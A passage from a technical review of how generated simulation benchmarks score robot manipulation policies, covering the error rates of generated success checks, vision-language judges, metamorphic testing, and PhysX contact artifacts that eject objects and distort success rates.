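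For generalisation, the researchers train a policy on 40 episodes per task and test it on versions with different starting positions, colours or objects.

The framework was applied to three pipelines, GenSim, RoboGen and BBSEA. RoboGen had the highest completion scores, but its scenes scored low on alignment because objects often collided and ended up in disarray. GenSim's scenes scored high on alignment, but its completion scores were low, partly because the vision-language model struggled with its overhead images. BBSEA had the most varied descriptions. RoboGen's movements were the easiest to predict, since all its episodes of a task began from the same state. Policies from all three pipelines generalised poorly. GenSim's earned between 0.08 and 0.32 of the full reward, and those from the other two scored zero.

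Chen and colleagues conclude that the scores agree closely with human judgment, but they compared only ten tasks, and some of the models they tried gave scores that correlated negatively with people's. The scores for description diversity also depended on the language model used to compute them. With one model, BBSEA scored 1.28 and GenSim 0.75; with another, they scored 0.28 and 0.25.

The framework is useful for judging training tasks, but some of its criteria are wrong for a test. The completion score favours tasks that the pipeline can already solve, as the expert filter does. The generalisation score rises when trained policies succeed on new versions of a task, so a set of easy tasks can score well. A hundred realistic, varied and very easy tasks could score highly on every measure and never make a decent policy fail. Fifty small variations of one awkward grasp would score badly on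 diversity but might expose a serious weakness.

A more direct check is to weaken a policy and see whether its score drops. Pfaff and colleagues did this in their 100 scenes, where the normal policy succeeded in 16% and a degraded version in 12%. They conclude that their system can detect meaningful differences in quality, but a difference of four scenes is too small to show that. Even if the degraded policy never succeeded where the normal one failed, the two would differ in only four scenes, and with two equally good policies, all four differences would favor the same policy one time in eight. The check is a good idea, but it needs many more scenes, or a set with fewer scenes that both policies fail.

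## Can a generated success check be trusted?

Even when the scenes are fixed and solvable, a mistake in the generated success check distorts the policy's measured success rate, and readers can't detect the mistake from the rate alone.

### Three ways to judge a can in a basket

Most generated checks are code that reads the simulator's state. For the can-and-basket task, the code might test whether the can's centre is inside the basket, whether the gripper has let go and whether the can has stopped moving. Such code takes almost no compute and returns the same result every time. But the model has to set the conditions and their thresholds, such as how slowly the can must move to count as still. With too few conditions, bad episodes will pass, as with Gen2Sim's microwave check, which tests only the door's angle.

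A vision-language model can also judge directly, from images of the can and the basket, whether the robot has done the task. Some systems give the model tools for looking up positions and contacts. Nobody has to write conditions for each task, but the model may misread an image or give a different answer if it judges the same episode again.

Comparing runs avoids having to define "in the basket". A tester runs the policy once, adds a mug at the far end of the table, and runs it again. The mug is irrelevant, so the gripper should follow nearly the same path. If it doesn't, something is probably wrong with the policy.

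Even when any of these methods correctly detects that the can is outside the basket, the policy may not have caused the failure, because a physics error may have thrown the can out.

### Scoring code for 20 tabletop tasks

Zhao and Yang tested generated code on 20 frozen tabletop scenes from EmbodiedStudio. The tasks included putting an apple in a bowl, hanging up a mug and sweeping debris into a dustpan. Four methods generated scoring programs for the same scenes: EmbodiedStudio, GenSim, RoboGen and RoboLab, a 2026 benchmark that generates simulated tasks for general-purpose policies.

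The researchers split the 20 requests into 65 requirements. A language model read each of the 80 programs three times and judged whether the code attempted each requirement and expressed it correctly, giving half credit for partial or uncertain cases. The researchers also replayed 120 sequences of simulator states through the programs, two successes and four failures per task. They labelled these sequences using the task instructions and measurements of contact and geometry.

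| Method | Requirements attempted | Requirements expressed correctly | Failures wrongly accepted | Successes wrongly rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenSim | 72% | 38% | 14 of 68 (21%) | 11 of 34 (32%) | 18 |
| RoboGen | 94% | 63% | 0 of 44 | 22 of 22 (100%) | 54 |
| RoboLab | 94% | 57% | 5 of 80 (6%) | 19 of 40 (48%) | 0 |
| EmbodiedStudio | 96% | 92% | 0 of 79 | 14 of 40 (35%) | 1 |

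Three of the methods attempted nearly every requirement, but only EmbodiedStudio usually got the code right. A task has just over three requirements on average, and one wrong condition can be enough to make a program reject a successful sequence. This may be why RoboGen's programs rejected every successful sequence they scored, even though they expressed 63% of the requirements correctly. Nine of RoboGen's 20 programs also had syntax errors and produced no result. The other 11 were 67% accurate because they labeled every sequence a failure, and two-thirds of the sequences they scored were failures.

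EmbodiedStudio's 14 false rejections came from eight tasks and had three causes:

- **Settling (7 cases).** The code required an object to be almost motionless for 0.4 to 0.8 seconds after release. It rejected correctly placed objects that were still swinging or settling slightly.
- **Contact (4 cases).** In the tasks with tongs and a dustpan, the code required the tool to touch every piece directly. It rejected episodes in which one piece of debris pushed another into the dustpan.
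- **Position and release (3 cases).** The limits on position or height were too narrow, or the code left out a valid way of finishing without a release.

All of these conditions look reasonable in the code. The errors appear only when someone runs the code on a successful episode that differs slightly from the one the model wrote the check for. Once found, each error is easy to correct without rebuilding the scene.

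A generated test usually has many layouts of each task, so the researchers also moved the objects and tried 80 more sequences, half of them successes. They did not change the scoring code, but they updated any task parameters that a method stored outside it. EmbodiedStudio's programs were right 84% of the time, compared with 28% to 60% for the other methods. Programs with hard-coded coordinates could not account for the new positions.

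The samples are small. If the 40 successes were independent, a measured false rejection rate of 35% would be consistent with a true rate of about 22% to 50%. Successes from the same task provide less information than independent ones, which would widen that range. Zero false acceptances in 79 failures is consistent with a true false acceptance rate of up to about 4%. The failures were also made for the study, so they may be harder or easier to recognise than a real policy's failures.

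The reviewer was gpt-6.1-sol, the same language model that wrote EmbodiedStudio's programs, and it may have been more likely to approve code in its own style. The replays are better evidence because their labels don't depend on the reviewer. They also show a smaller lead for EmbodiedStudio, which gave the right verdict on 105 of the 120 sequences, compared with 96 for RoboLab. The reviewer's scores for correct code were 35 points apart. EmbodiedStudio also had the advantage of simulator feedback while writing its checks.

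### How 100 failures become 415

Suppose a policy succeeds in 900 of 1,000 episodes and fails in 100. A check with EmbodiedStudio's measured error rates never accepts a failure but rejects 35% of successes, so it would report all 100 real failures plus 315 false ones. Only 24% of the reported failures would be real, and the policy's success rate would appear to be 58.5% instead of 90%.

In general, let f be the true failure rate, α the share of failures that the check wrongly accepts, and β the share of successes that it wrongly rejects. Then

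reported failure rate r = f(1 − α) + (1 − f)β,

share of reported failures that are real = f(1 − α)/r,

share of accepted episodes that are real successes = (1 − f)(1 − β)/(1 − r).

The problem gets worse as policies improve. If the policy fails in only 1% of episodes, the same check reports about 357 failures, of which 10 are real. Someone studying the policy's weaknesses would watch roughly 35 successful episodes for every real failure.

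The same check works well for selecting training data. It accepts 585 of the 1,000 episodes, all of them real successes. It also rejects 315 real successes, but these are easy to replace. The main drawback is that the rejected successes aren't a random selection, so the training data might not include any episodes in which a mug swings on its hook. That probably does little harm.

This depends on how often the expert succeeds. If the false acceptance rate were actually 4% instead of zero, and the expert succeeded in 90% of episodes, only about four of the 589 accepted episodes would be failures. With the same false acceptance rate but an expert that succeeded in only 10% of episodes, the check would accept 65 successes and 36 failures, so more than a third of the demonstrations would be wrong.

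If α and β are known, a tester can correct the reported rate:

f = (r − β)/(1 − α − β).

With r = 0.415, α = 0 and β = 0.35, this gives the correct 10%. The result is very sensitive to β. If the tester estimates β as 0.30, the result rises to 16%, and with 0.40 it falls to 2.5%. Forty labelled successes are too few to measure β precisely enough for this correction to be much use.

A faulty check can rank policies in the wrong order, even though it applies the same rules to all of them. The order is correct if α and β are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, though the reported gaps between policies shrink. But the chance of a false rejection often depends on how the robot moves. Suppose one policy fails in 10% of episodes and tends to leave objects swinging, so the check rejects 35% of its successes. Another fails in 20% but puts objects down gently, so the check rejects only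 10% of its successes. The reported failure rates are 41.5% and 28%, so the second policy looks better even though it fails twice as often.

### Checking every step

A check on the final state can also accept an episode that went badly. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that were supposed to put an object in a cabinet and close the door. In many of the episodes that counted as successes, the robot had accidentally dropped the object outside, next to the door, and then pushed it in by closing the door. The check accepted these episodes because the object ended up inside with the door shut.

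MANGO generates code that checks the steps of a task as well as its end. It splits "store the bottle of water in the fridge" into four smaller tasks: `Open(Fridge)`, `Pick(Bottle)`, `Place(Bottle, Fridge)` and `Close(Fridge)`. Each has its own test, such as whether the fridge door is open or whether the robot is holding the bottle, and the episode succeeds only if all of them pass. Some steps must happen in order, while others can happen in any order, such as putting away two unrelated objects.

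The system first builds a library of small tasks from a set of instructions, then writes a test for each task using the simulator's functions, and finally breaks each full instruction into tasks from the library. Language-model agents called the Generator, the Assessor and the Judge produce and revise the output of each stage. Because the tests take objects as arguments, the test for `Place(Bottle, Fridge)` could also be used for `Place(Can, Basket)`.

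On two benchmarks, LIBERO_10 and RoboCasa Humanoid Tabletop, MANGO's checks detected about as many failures as the benchmarks' handwritten end-state checks. MANGO's checks also identified which step failed, which helps with debugging because a robot that can't open the fridge needs different training from one that drops the bottle. But similar failure counts are weaker evidence than agreement on each episode, and the handwritten checks are an imperfect standard, as the cabinet example shows.

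Checking more steps also creates more chances for a false rejection. If each of four tests independently rejects 5% of good attempts, together they reject about 19% of them (1 − 0.95⁴). A policy may also find a valid method that the steps don't allow, such as pushing an object into place without picking it up. Whether that should count as a success depends on what the person who gave the instruction wanted.

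### An agent that can query the simulator

Pfaff and colleagues used an evaluator agent to score the 100 SceneSmith episodes for each of their two pick-and-place policies. The agent receives the task description and the final state of the scene. It can list the objects, measure the distance between any two, test whether one supports another, and request images from several angles. To check whether the can was in the basket, it could look up their positions and contacts, then inspect an image if those were inconclusive.

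The researchers labelled 300 scene states by hand: the initial state of each of the 100 scenes and the final state after each of the two policies had run. The agent's judgment matched the human label on 299 of them, or 99.7%. In the one exception, a piece of fruit landed on the edge of a plate, and the human labelled the result a success while the agent judged it a failure.

That is a very good result, but most of the 300 cases were failures. The prompts for the scenes require that the task isn't already done at the start, and the policies succeeded in only 16 and 12 of their 100 episodes. A program that always returned "failure" would have matched the researchers' judgments about 90% of the time.

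The agent accepted none of about 270 failures, so its false acceptance rate is probably below about 1%. It rejected one of about 29 successes, a false rejection rate of 3%, but with so few successes the true rate could be as high as about 18%. In the example with 1,000 episodes, a 3% rate would add 27 false failures to the 100 real ones, and an 18% rate would add 162.

The tasks were also well suited to this method. All four ended with an object on or in something else: fruit on a plate, a can on a table, a cup in a sink and a water bottle on a coffee table. The distance and support tools can check most of that directly. An agent that receives only the final state can't tell whether the robot opened the drawer before inserting the pen, used the tongs as instructed, or knocked over a glass and later put it back. It would need a record of the whole episode, and its accuracy might not stay near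 99.7%. Pfaff and colleagues also note that the agent isn't deterministic, so rescoring the same episode may change the result.

### A model that only watches the video

*VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a vision-language model could judge success without access to the simulator's state. It gave the model the robot's instruction and the frames of a video in order, then asked whether the robot had succeeded or failed. The videos came from simulated episodes by three VLA models on four tasks, with 516 successes and 516 failures. *VISOR* tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, running each ten times.

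They report precision P, the share of accepted videos that were real successes, and recall R, the share of real successes that the model accepted. The false rejection rate is 1 − R. Because the numbers of successes and failures were equal, the false acceptance rate is R(1 − P)/P. This gives approximately:

| Task | GPT-4.1: failures accepted | GPT-4.1: successes rejected | Gemini 2.5 Flash: failures accepted | Gemini 2.5 Flash: successes rejected |
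|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5% | 75% | 57% | 27% |
| Pick up an object | 16% | 46% | 54% | 16% |
| Put an object in another | 2% | 26% | 18% | 35% |
| Put an object on another | 3% | 25% | 42% | 13% |

GPT-4.1 was strict and Gemini was lenient. GPT-4.1's error rates were not far from those of EmbodiedStudio's code on putting one object in another, the closest match to the can-and-basket task. "Near" was hardest for both models, probably because the benchmark's check requires a gap of less than 5 centimetres, which is hard to judge from video.

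The precision figures look better than they would in a test of a good policy. On the task of putting one object in another, 98% of the videos that GPT-4.1 accepted were successes. But if a policy failed in 100 of 1,000 episodes, GPT-4.1 would report about 333 failures, and only about 98 of them would be real.

Many false acceptances involved episodes that were nearly complete or movements that merely resembled the task. In one case, the model accepted an episode in which the robot put a Coca-Cola can in a basket instead of a Pepsi can. Code that reads the position of the Pepsi can wouldn't make that mistake, which is a good reason to give a model access to the simulator's state when it is available.

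The models' confidence would do little to help people decide which answers to review. On every task, the average probability they gave their chosen answer was at least 98% for GPT-4.1 and over 99.9% for Gemini. Their uncertainty correlated only weakly with the size of the error, at most 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.31 for Gemini. Repeating the question wouldn't help much either, because the results barely changed between runs.

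The models also rated how well the robot had done the task, but less accurately. GPT-4.1 gave the exact quality level in at most 48% of cases, and Gemini in at most 30%. They often missed hesitation, shaky grasps and slight collisions.

A verdict costs about $0.03 and takes about 7 seconds, so scoring 1,000 episodes costs around $30. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are from 2025, and current models may well do much better. Anyone who uses a newer model as a check will still have to measure its error rates, because its confidence may be no more informative than theirs.

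### Comparing one run with another

Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, used relations between runs. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and they use it when the correct output of a program is hard to specify but the effect of a change to its input is easy to predict. Three of the changes should leave the robot's path nearly the same:

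- replacing the verb with a synonym, such as "grab the apple" for "pick the apple"
- adding an object away from the target
- changing the brightness of the light

Two other changes should alter the robot's path. If the instruction becomes "don't pick the apple", the robot should do something different or stay still. If the apple moves, the path should change roughly in proportion to how far the apple moved.

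The researchers measure the difference between two paths with the Fréchet distance. If one point travels along each path from start to finish, free to change speed but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance is the smallest possible value of the largest gap between them. Whether a pair of runs violates the relation depends on whether this distance exceeds a set limit.

The study covered five VLA models, two simulated robots and four tasks. It began with 1,864 successful runs and applied all five changes to each, which gave 9,320 pairs. The researchers also ran the benchmark's ordinary state check on every changed run:

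| Distance limit | Violated the relation only | Failed the state check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 3,527 | 640 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m | 1,991 | 1,776 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m | 882 | 2,877 | 1,418 |

The state check failed 4,295 of the changed runs, or 46%, regardless of the distance limit. Violations of the relations fell from 7,182 to 2,300 as the limit rose. The researchers had set the three limits near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis, so the number of violations depends largely on that choice and isn't a count of the policies' actual failures.

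A violation may also be harmless if the task succeeds. A robot could approach the apple from the left in one run and from the right in the next, and both approaches might be good. Running each unchanged scene twice would show how much of the distance between runs comes from ordinary variation.

The relations find problems that a state check misses. Two experts described a sample of 192 failures, half from each method. The state check mostly found incomplete tasks and actions in the wrong order, while the relations more often found collisions, unstable movements and needlessly long paths. Adding an irrelevant object caused the most violations in most combinations of model and task, which is a weakness in a robot meant for cluttered kitchens.

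But the relations can't replace a success check, because a policy that misses the basket in the same way both times still satisfies the relation. Valle and colleagues avoided this by starting only from runs that had passed the state check, so they still needed that check for the first run of every pair. The method is best used to get more information from a task whose basic check already works.

### What the check is used for

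*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) surveys about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, from human ratings to a policy's own confidence. It compares these methods on availability (how cheap, early and frequent the verdicts are) and credibility (how much a high score reveals about the task). Its main conclusion is that credibility tends to fall as availability rises. Human raters come closest to judging what the task was meant to achieve, but they are slow and expensive. A policy's own confidence costs almost nothing to obtain, but it describes the policy rather than the result.

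Generated code complicates this trade-off. In a simulator, it is as easy to run and as repeatable as handwritten code, and it reads the same exact positions, but its credibility depends on whether anyone has compared it with the task. Wan and colleagues point out that some systems test generated checks only to confirm that they run. In Zhao and Yang's study, RoboLab's programs ran on all 120 sequences but rejected almost half of the successes.

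Wan and colleagues also explain why one accuracy figure isn't enough. When a check is used to select training data, a false acceptance adds a failure to the data, whereas an error in comparing policies may lead a developer to release the wrong one. They therefore recommend reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately, with the number of labels used to measure each. They also recommend reporting how closely two human labellers agree and what kind of episodes were used. The kind of episode matters because one learned check was eight percentage points less accurate on artificial video than on recordings of the same tasks. These recommendations also apply to handwritten benchmarks, which rarely report the error rates of their own checks.

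Errors in a success check become more serious when training or testing selects for them. A policy trained against a check will tend to find any behaviour that the check wrongly accepts. A search for failures will tend to collect good episodes that the check wrongly rejects, and these could make up most of the results even if false rejections are rare.

Human review is practical if it concentrates on the right episodes. In the example with 415 reported failures, a person who watched each one for 13 seconds, about as long as one of GenSim's reviewers spent on a task, would find the 100 real ones in an hour and a half. A random sample of 100 reported failures would contain about 24 real ones, giving an estimated failure rate of roughly 7% to 13% for the policy.

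The reviewer should also watch some accepted episodes. If the reviewer watches 100 of the 585 accepted episodes and finds no failures, the share of failures among all 585 is probably below 3%, or at most about 17 episodes. This takes about 20 more minutes. Without it, the only evidence that the check never accepts a failure would be 79 sequences from other scenes.

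## Did the policy fail, or did the simulator?

In one episode of RoboTwin's Place Can Basket task, LingBot-VA lowered the can into the basket and let go. The can was drifting at 0.2 metres per second when, within a single 4-millisecond physics step, its speed jumped to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. It flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The success check correctly detected that the can wasn't in the basket, even though the policy had put it there.

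Zhou and colleagues call this a contact artifact, meaning sudden motion that starts at a contact and that neither the robot nor gravity explains. A can launched upward at 22 metres per second could rise about 25 metres. But the jump is over in less time than the camera takes to record its next image, so someone watching the footage sees the can fly off without seeing why. For their study, released in October 2026, they built SimuGuard, a tool to find such episodes, trace their cause and measure how often they determine a result.

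### How a physics engine separates objects

Because an engine moves objects in steps, two of them can end up partly inside each other, and the engine has to push them apart. MuJoCo, the engine behind LIBERO and RoboCasa, does this gradually over several steps. PhysX, the NVIDIA engine behind RoboTwin, tries to remove the whole overlap in one step. For an overlap of 21.5 millimetres, that takes a speed of

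0.0215 m / 0.004 s ≈ 5.4 m/s.

This is a known problem. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* has an entry titled "Overlapping objects explode", which recommends limiting how fast the engine pushes objects apart. The entry is about objects that really overlap, for example because a program created them in the same place.

Across 99 artifacts on this task, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 millimetres between the can and the basket at the step where the jump began, but the two did not overlap. In the 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the colliding parts were a median of 15 millimetres apart at the start of that step, and the can moved less than 1 millimetre during it.

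The error comes from the way PhysX measures distance. The engine represents the basket as 54 convex pieces, some of them very small because the walls are thin. To find the closest points of two pieces, it runs a standard algorithm called GJK, which works with triangles and ignores any that are too thin to be useful. Version 5.3.1 of PhysX ignores a triangle with corners a, b and c if

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³,

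with lengths in metres. The left side is four times the square of the triangle's area. For a right triangle with two equal sides of length L, it is L⁴, so PhysX ignores the triangle whenever L is below about 1.9 centimetres. Perfectly good triangles on a thin basket wall fail this test. The algorithm then stops early with the wrong points, and PhysX may measure from the wrong side of a piece. It reports the gap plus the thickness of the piece as an overlap.

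PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which corresponds to an L of about a third of a millimetre, but RoboTwin's simulator still contains the older version. The researchers ran the contact code outside the simulator on 20 false contacts. The code reproduced all 20 with the old threshold and none with the new one, while four real overlaps kept their depth. Since the two versions of the code differed only in the threshold, this is very good evidence that the old threshold caused the false contacts.

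To compare engines, the researchers also placed the can at 300 positions in the basket, nearly all with a real overlap between the two, and let each engine separate them. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 metre per second and travelled at least 4 centimetres.

| Engine and setting | Can thrown | Exit speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 |
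| PhysX, separation capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 |
| PhysX, separation capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 |
| MuJoCo, default settings | 5% | 0.56 |
| MuJoCo, faster separation | 42% | 1.99 |

MuJoCo is gentler by default, but the last row shows that this depends on its settings. It can also report false contacts. In one LIBERO episode, it reported that a mug was 243 millimetres deep in part of a microwave, while its own distance function gave 1.4 millimetres. The mug shot out of the gripper and the episode failed. Artifacts were rare in the MuJoCo benchmarks, occurring in two of 400 LIBERO episodes and five of 300 RoboCasa episodes, all below 1.6 metres per second.

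### Recording, detecting, replaying and rerunning

SimuGuard attaches to a benchmark's own evaluation script. At every physics step, it records the motor commands, the position and velocity of every body, and all contacts. In RoboTwin, recording adds roughly two to three seconds of computing time per simulated second. The objects followed identical paths with the recorder on and off.

The detector first selects any object that touched something within the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and has just changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one step. The object must then travel at least 4 centimetres, either flying free or colliding violently with its container. To exclude motion that gravity could explain, the detector keeps the event only if the object is moving more than 1.5 times as fast as it would from falling. An object that falls from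 height h reaches a speed of √(2gh), which is about 2 metres per second after a drop of 20 centimetres. The detector also excludes objects carried along by something the robot pushed, such as bread in a moving basket.

To replay an episode, SimuGuard rebuilds the scene from its seed and repeats the recorded motor commands from the first step. It can't start from a saved state halfway through, because PhysX doesn't restore contacts exactly and the replay drifts from the recording. It also has to restore the commanded gripper opening, which RoboTwin's success checks use. In one bowl-stacking task, restoring that value increased the number of replays that matched the recorded outcome from seven of 12 to all 12.

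Exact replay makes a controlled experiment possible. SimuGuard repeats the episode up to 0.1 seconds before the first artifact, then caps the separation speed of the affected object at 1 metre per second for 0.3 seconds. If the episode now passes, the violent separation caused the failure. The cap starts just before the artifact because a change at the start of the episode alters every grasp that follows, and such changes also rescued failures that had no artifact. The short cap changed no outcomes in 133 control episodes without artifacts.

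### How often the artifacts decided the result

The artifacts were concentrated in five RoboTwin tasks that put objects into thin-walled containers, including baskets and stacked bowls. LingBot-VA failed 44 times on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. On the other 45 tasks, 12 of its 146 failures contained one. Five robotics engineers reviewed 40 flagged clips from the can task and judged the motion implausible in 37. In 38 of the 40, they judged that the robot had been acting sensibly up to that point.

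An artifact in a failed episode doesn't prove that it caused the failure. When the 40 failed episodes were replayed with the separation speed capped, 21 succeeded. The can may also jump and land back in the basket. Of the 19 successful episodes that contained an artifact, 10 failed in the replay. Using the replayed outcomes instead of the recorded ones raises the success rate on the five tasks from 83.1% to 87.3%.

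The scripted expert had the same trouble. RoboTwin skipped 22 seeds of the can task because the expert failed on them, and 16 of those failed attempts contained an artifact. With the cap, the expert succeeded on 13 of the 16. The expert filter had therefore removed some solvable scenes because of a physics error, before any policy had tried them.

Zhou and colleagues then changed the threshold in RoboTwin's copy of PhysX and ran new episodes. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes on the five container tasks, compared with 89 in the released engine, and none contained an artifact. The new threshold also alters some ordinary contacts while the robot grasps an object, but LingBot-VA's successes on 39 other tasks fell only from 721 to 719 of 780.

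### Do the rankings match a real robot better?

The researchers also compared five policies in both versions of the engine with the same models on a real two-armed robot, after fine-tuning each on 100 real demonstrations per task:

| Policy | Successes on the real robot (of 30) | In the released engine (of 100) | In the repaired engine (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 24 | 89 | 98 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 23 | 86 | 98 |
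| LingBot-VLA | 21 | 82 | 95 |
| HyVLA | 20 | 90 | 94 |
| StarVLA | 10 | 60 | 71 |

The rank correlation with the real robot rose from 0.40 to 0.97, where 1 means the same order. But only four successes in 30 separate the top four policies on the real robot, so their true order is uncertain. The order in simulation is uncertain too. In a further 200 episodes in the repaired engine, HyVLA succeeded 196 times, bringing its total to 290 of 300, or 96.7%. That would move it above LingBot-VLA, and the simulated order would no longer match the real one. The repair probably makes the comparison fairer, but this experiment is too small to show that the simulator now predicts real performance better.

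On RoboDojo, a benchmark with both simulated and real tasks, correcting for simulator artifacts did not change the ranking of eight policies, and the correlation between simulated scores and real success stayed at 0.81. Most of these policies were weak, and an artifact can't lower a score much if the policy would have failed anyway.

### Bounds on the true success rate

A benchmark can limit the possible effect of artifacts without rerunning anything. Let N be the number of scored episodes and S the number of successes. Let A be the set of episodes with an artifact, |A| the number of them, and S_A the number of successes among them. If every episode in A should have failed, the success rate would be

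(S − S_A)/N.

If every one should have succeeded, it would be

(S − S_A + |A|)/N.

For LingBot-VA on the five container tasks, N = 260, S = 216, |A| = 59 and S_A = 19. The reported rate is 216/260 (83.1%), with a lower bound of 197/260 (75.8%) and an upper bound of 256/260 (98.5%). HyVLA's reported rate is 90.0%, with bounds of 86.0% and 96.0%. HyVLA's reported rate is seven points higher, but the two ranges overlap, so the recordings alone can't show which policy was better.

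The range is |A|/N wide, or 23 percentage points here. Over all 50 tasks, LingBot-VA had artifacts in 80 of 2,060 episodes, and the same formulas give a range of only 89.4% to 93.3%. So an average over many tasks can hide a serious problem in a few of them.

The bounds assume that the detector missed nothing important. When the researchers replayed the recorded actions in the repaired engine, three of the four unflagged failures passed, so missed artifacts caused at most three failures. False alarms are a bigger problem on other benchmarks. In a human review, only 26% of flagged episodes on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo contained a real artifact. Treating every flag as real makes the range much too wide, so a person has to check at least a sample of the flags. The bounds also leave out sampling error.

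### Why dropping flagged episodes isn't neutral

The simplest correction is to delete every episode with an artifact. For LingBot-VA, this leaves 197 successes in 201 episodes, or 98.0%. This assumes that the deleted episodes would have succeeded as often as the others, but they could have succeeded more or less often.

Suppose a policy misses the basket in 20 of 100 episodes and places the can correctly in the other 80, but the simulator throws the can out in 40 of those 80. The benchmark score is 40%. Deleting those 40 episodes leaves 40 successes in 60, or 67%, although the policy placed the can correctly in 80%. The policy's 20 failures all stay in the sample because a can that never reaches the basket can't be thrown out of it. But if clumsy placements cause more artifacts than careful ones, deletion removes many of the episodes in which the policy was likely to fail, and the score comes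 out too high.

Deletion also changes the mix of tasks. The can task accounts for 35% of LingBot-VA's episodes on the five tasks before deletion, but only 26% after. All 12 failures in stacking three bowls contained an artifact, so deleting them gives that task a perfect score. The order of the two policies also reverses, with LingBot-VA at 98.0% and HyVLA at 95.6%.

Deletion happened to give a good estimate here, since LingBot-VA also succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes in the repaired engine. The replay estimate of 87.3% was probably too low because a replay repeats the old actions, so the policy can't react if the can ends up somewhere else. But nobody could have known which estimate was better without repairing the engine. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the number of artifacts with every success rate and fixing their cause when artifacts are frequent.

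### What this implies for generated scenes

Many researchers use RoboTwin's 50 tasks, and the can and basket in them are fixed assets. A generated test, by contrast, may contain thousands of objects that nobody has inspected. No study covered here measures how often contact artifacts determine whether an episode succeeds in such scenes, but there are good reasons to infer that they cause problems.

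Many generated scenes already contain real overlaps. In *SceneBloom*, Liu, Qin and Wan (2026) generated 50 rooms with each of several systems. In Holodeck's rooms, 32.7% of objects were in a collision, and 78% of rooms had at least one. SAGE had fewer colliding objects, 12.7%, but 78% of its rooms also had at least one. Only 45.1% of SAGE's objects were stable in this test.

Letting a scene settle before the robot moves resolves many of these overlaps. In LIBERO, 650 of 2,000 stored starting states have objects that overlap the floor or a table by up to 38 millimetres. MuJoCo pushes these objects out, and they come to rest before the policy acts. The policy tested succeeded in 96.2% of episodes that began with an overlap and 94.8% of the others, so the overlaps did not visibly reduce its success rate.

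Letting objects settle can't reveal a false contact that appears only when a robot puts something into a basket. When a pipeline such as SceneSmith splits a thin-walled bowl or basket into convex pieces, some will tend to be small. The pipeline's mass estimates can also matter a great deal. When Zhou and colleagues changed a can's mass from 10 to 100 grams, LingBot-VA's success rate on the task rose from 74.4% to 95.6%. If a language model guessed the wrong mass, the score could change just as much while the scene looked the same.

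Reviewing assets helps but takes work. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) describes a collection of 129,000 objects that passed filters for scale, textures, collision shapes and other properties. People annotated simple collision shapes by hand for one of its libraries and tuned jointed objects by operating them with a simulated arm. Over 95% of its environments passed stability and manipulation checks, though in one set of scenes only 63% passed the test of moving parts. A pipeline that creates new objects for every scene would have to automate most of this. One simple addition would be to drop a few objects into each container and check whether any fly out.

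### Why a search for failures collects simulator errors

When a program searches for failures, simulator errors can make up a larger share of the failures it finds. Suppose a generator has 100 baskets, and the policy truly fails in 2% of episodes with each one. One basket has a faulty wall that ejects 40% of correctly placed objects. In 10,000 episodes spread evenly over the baskets, there would be about 200 real failures and 39 false ones. If a search program instead spent half its episodes on the faulty basket because of its high failure rate, it would find about 200 real failures and 1,960 false ones, so the faulty wall would cause about 91% of the recorded failures.

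This example is invented, but search programs have a long record of finding such errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about programs that evolve solutions by selecting those with high scores. One of its four categories is "unintended debugging", in which the search discovers and exploits an unknown bug. A search that rewards robot failures would reward one caused by a faulty basket as much as one caused by a clumsy grasp.

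The closest measurement comes from self-driving cars. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which lane-keeping systems fail. They repeated a sample of the failures five times in each simulator that the search had not used, and counted a failure as valid only if the car failed every time. The share of valid failures was 47% when the search used one simulator, and 70% when it used two and favoured roads on which the two simulators agreed.

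The gap is partly because failures in the first group had to recur in two new simulators instead of one. A failure that doesn't recur may also be a real weakness that depends on how the road looks in one simulator. Still, about half of the failures from an ordinary search depended on the simulator. Robot manipulation involves far more contact than keeping a car in its lane, so the problem is unlikely to be much smaller there.

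### How to sort a recorded failure

The evidence suggests the following order for working out what caused a failure:

1. Replay the recorded actions from the first physics step. If the replay doesn't match the recording, find out what the recording missed before blaming the policy or the simulator.
2. Run the policy again on the same seed, perhaps five times. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists the physics engine, rounding, image processing and communication delays among the reasons why identical tests can end differently. A failure that happens once in five runs still counts, but as one in five.
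3. Inspect the scene before the robot moves. Look for overlapping objects and missing functions, such as RoboGen's printer without a movable tray, and confirm that an expert or a person can solve the task. If the scene is faulty, remove it for every policy.
4. Compare the outcome with the instruction, because the success check may be wrong. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, found 61 defects in the checks of three handwritten benchmarks, 21 of which rejected valid ways of doing a task. Correcting the checks changed the verdict on up to 9.1% of a policy's episodes. After any correction, rescore every policy.
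5. Search the physics record for unexplained motion and watch what happened just before it. If the robot had already dropped the can on the floor, a later artifact doesn't excuse the failure. If there is no such motion and the earlier steps found no fault, attribute the failure to the policy.
6. If the robot was on track, rerun the recorded actions with the separation speed capped just before the artifact. If the episode passes, record a false failure. If it still fails, leave it unresolved for now, since the recorded actions may no longer fit the situation.
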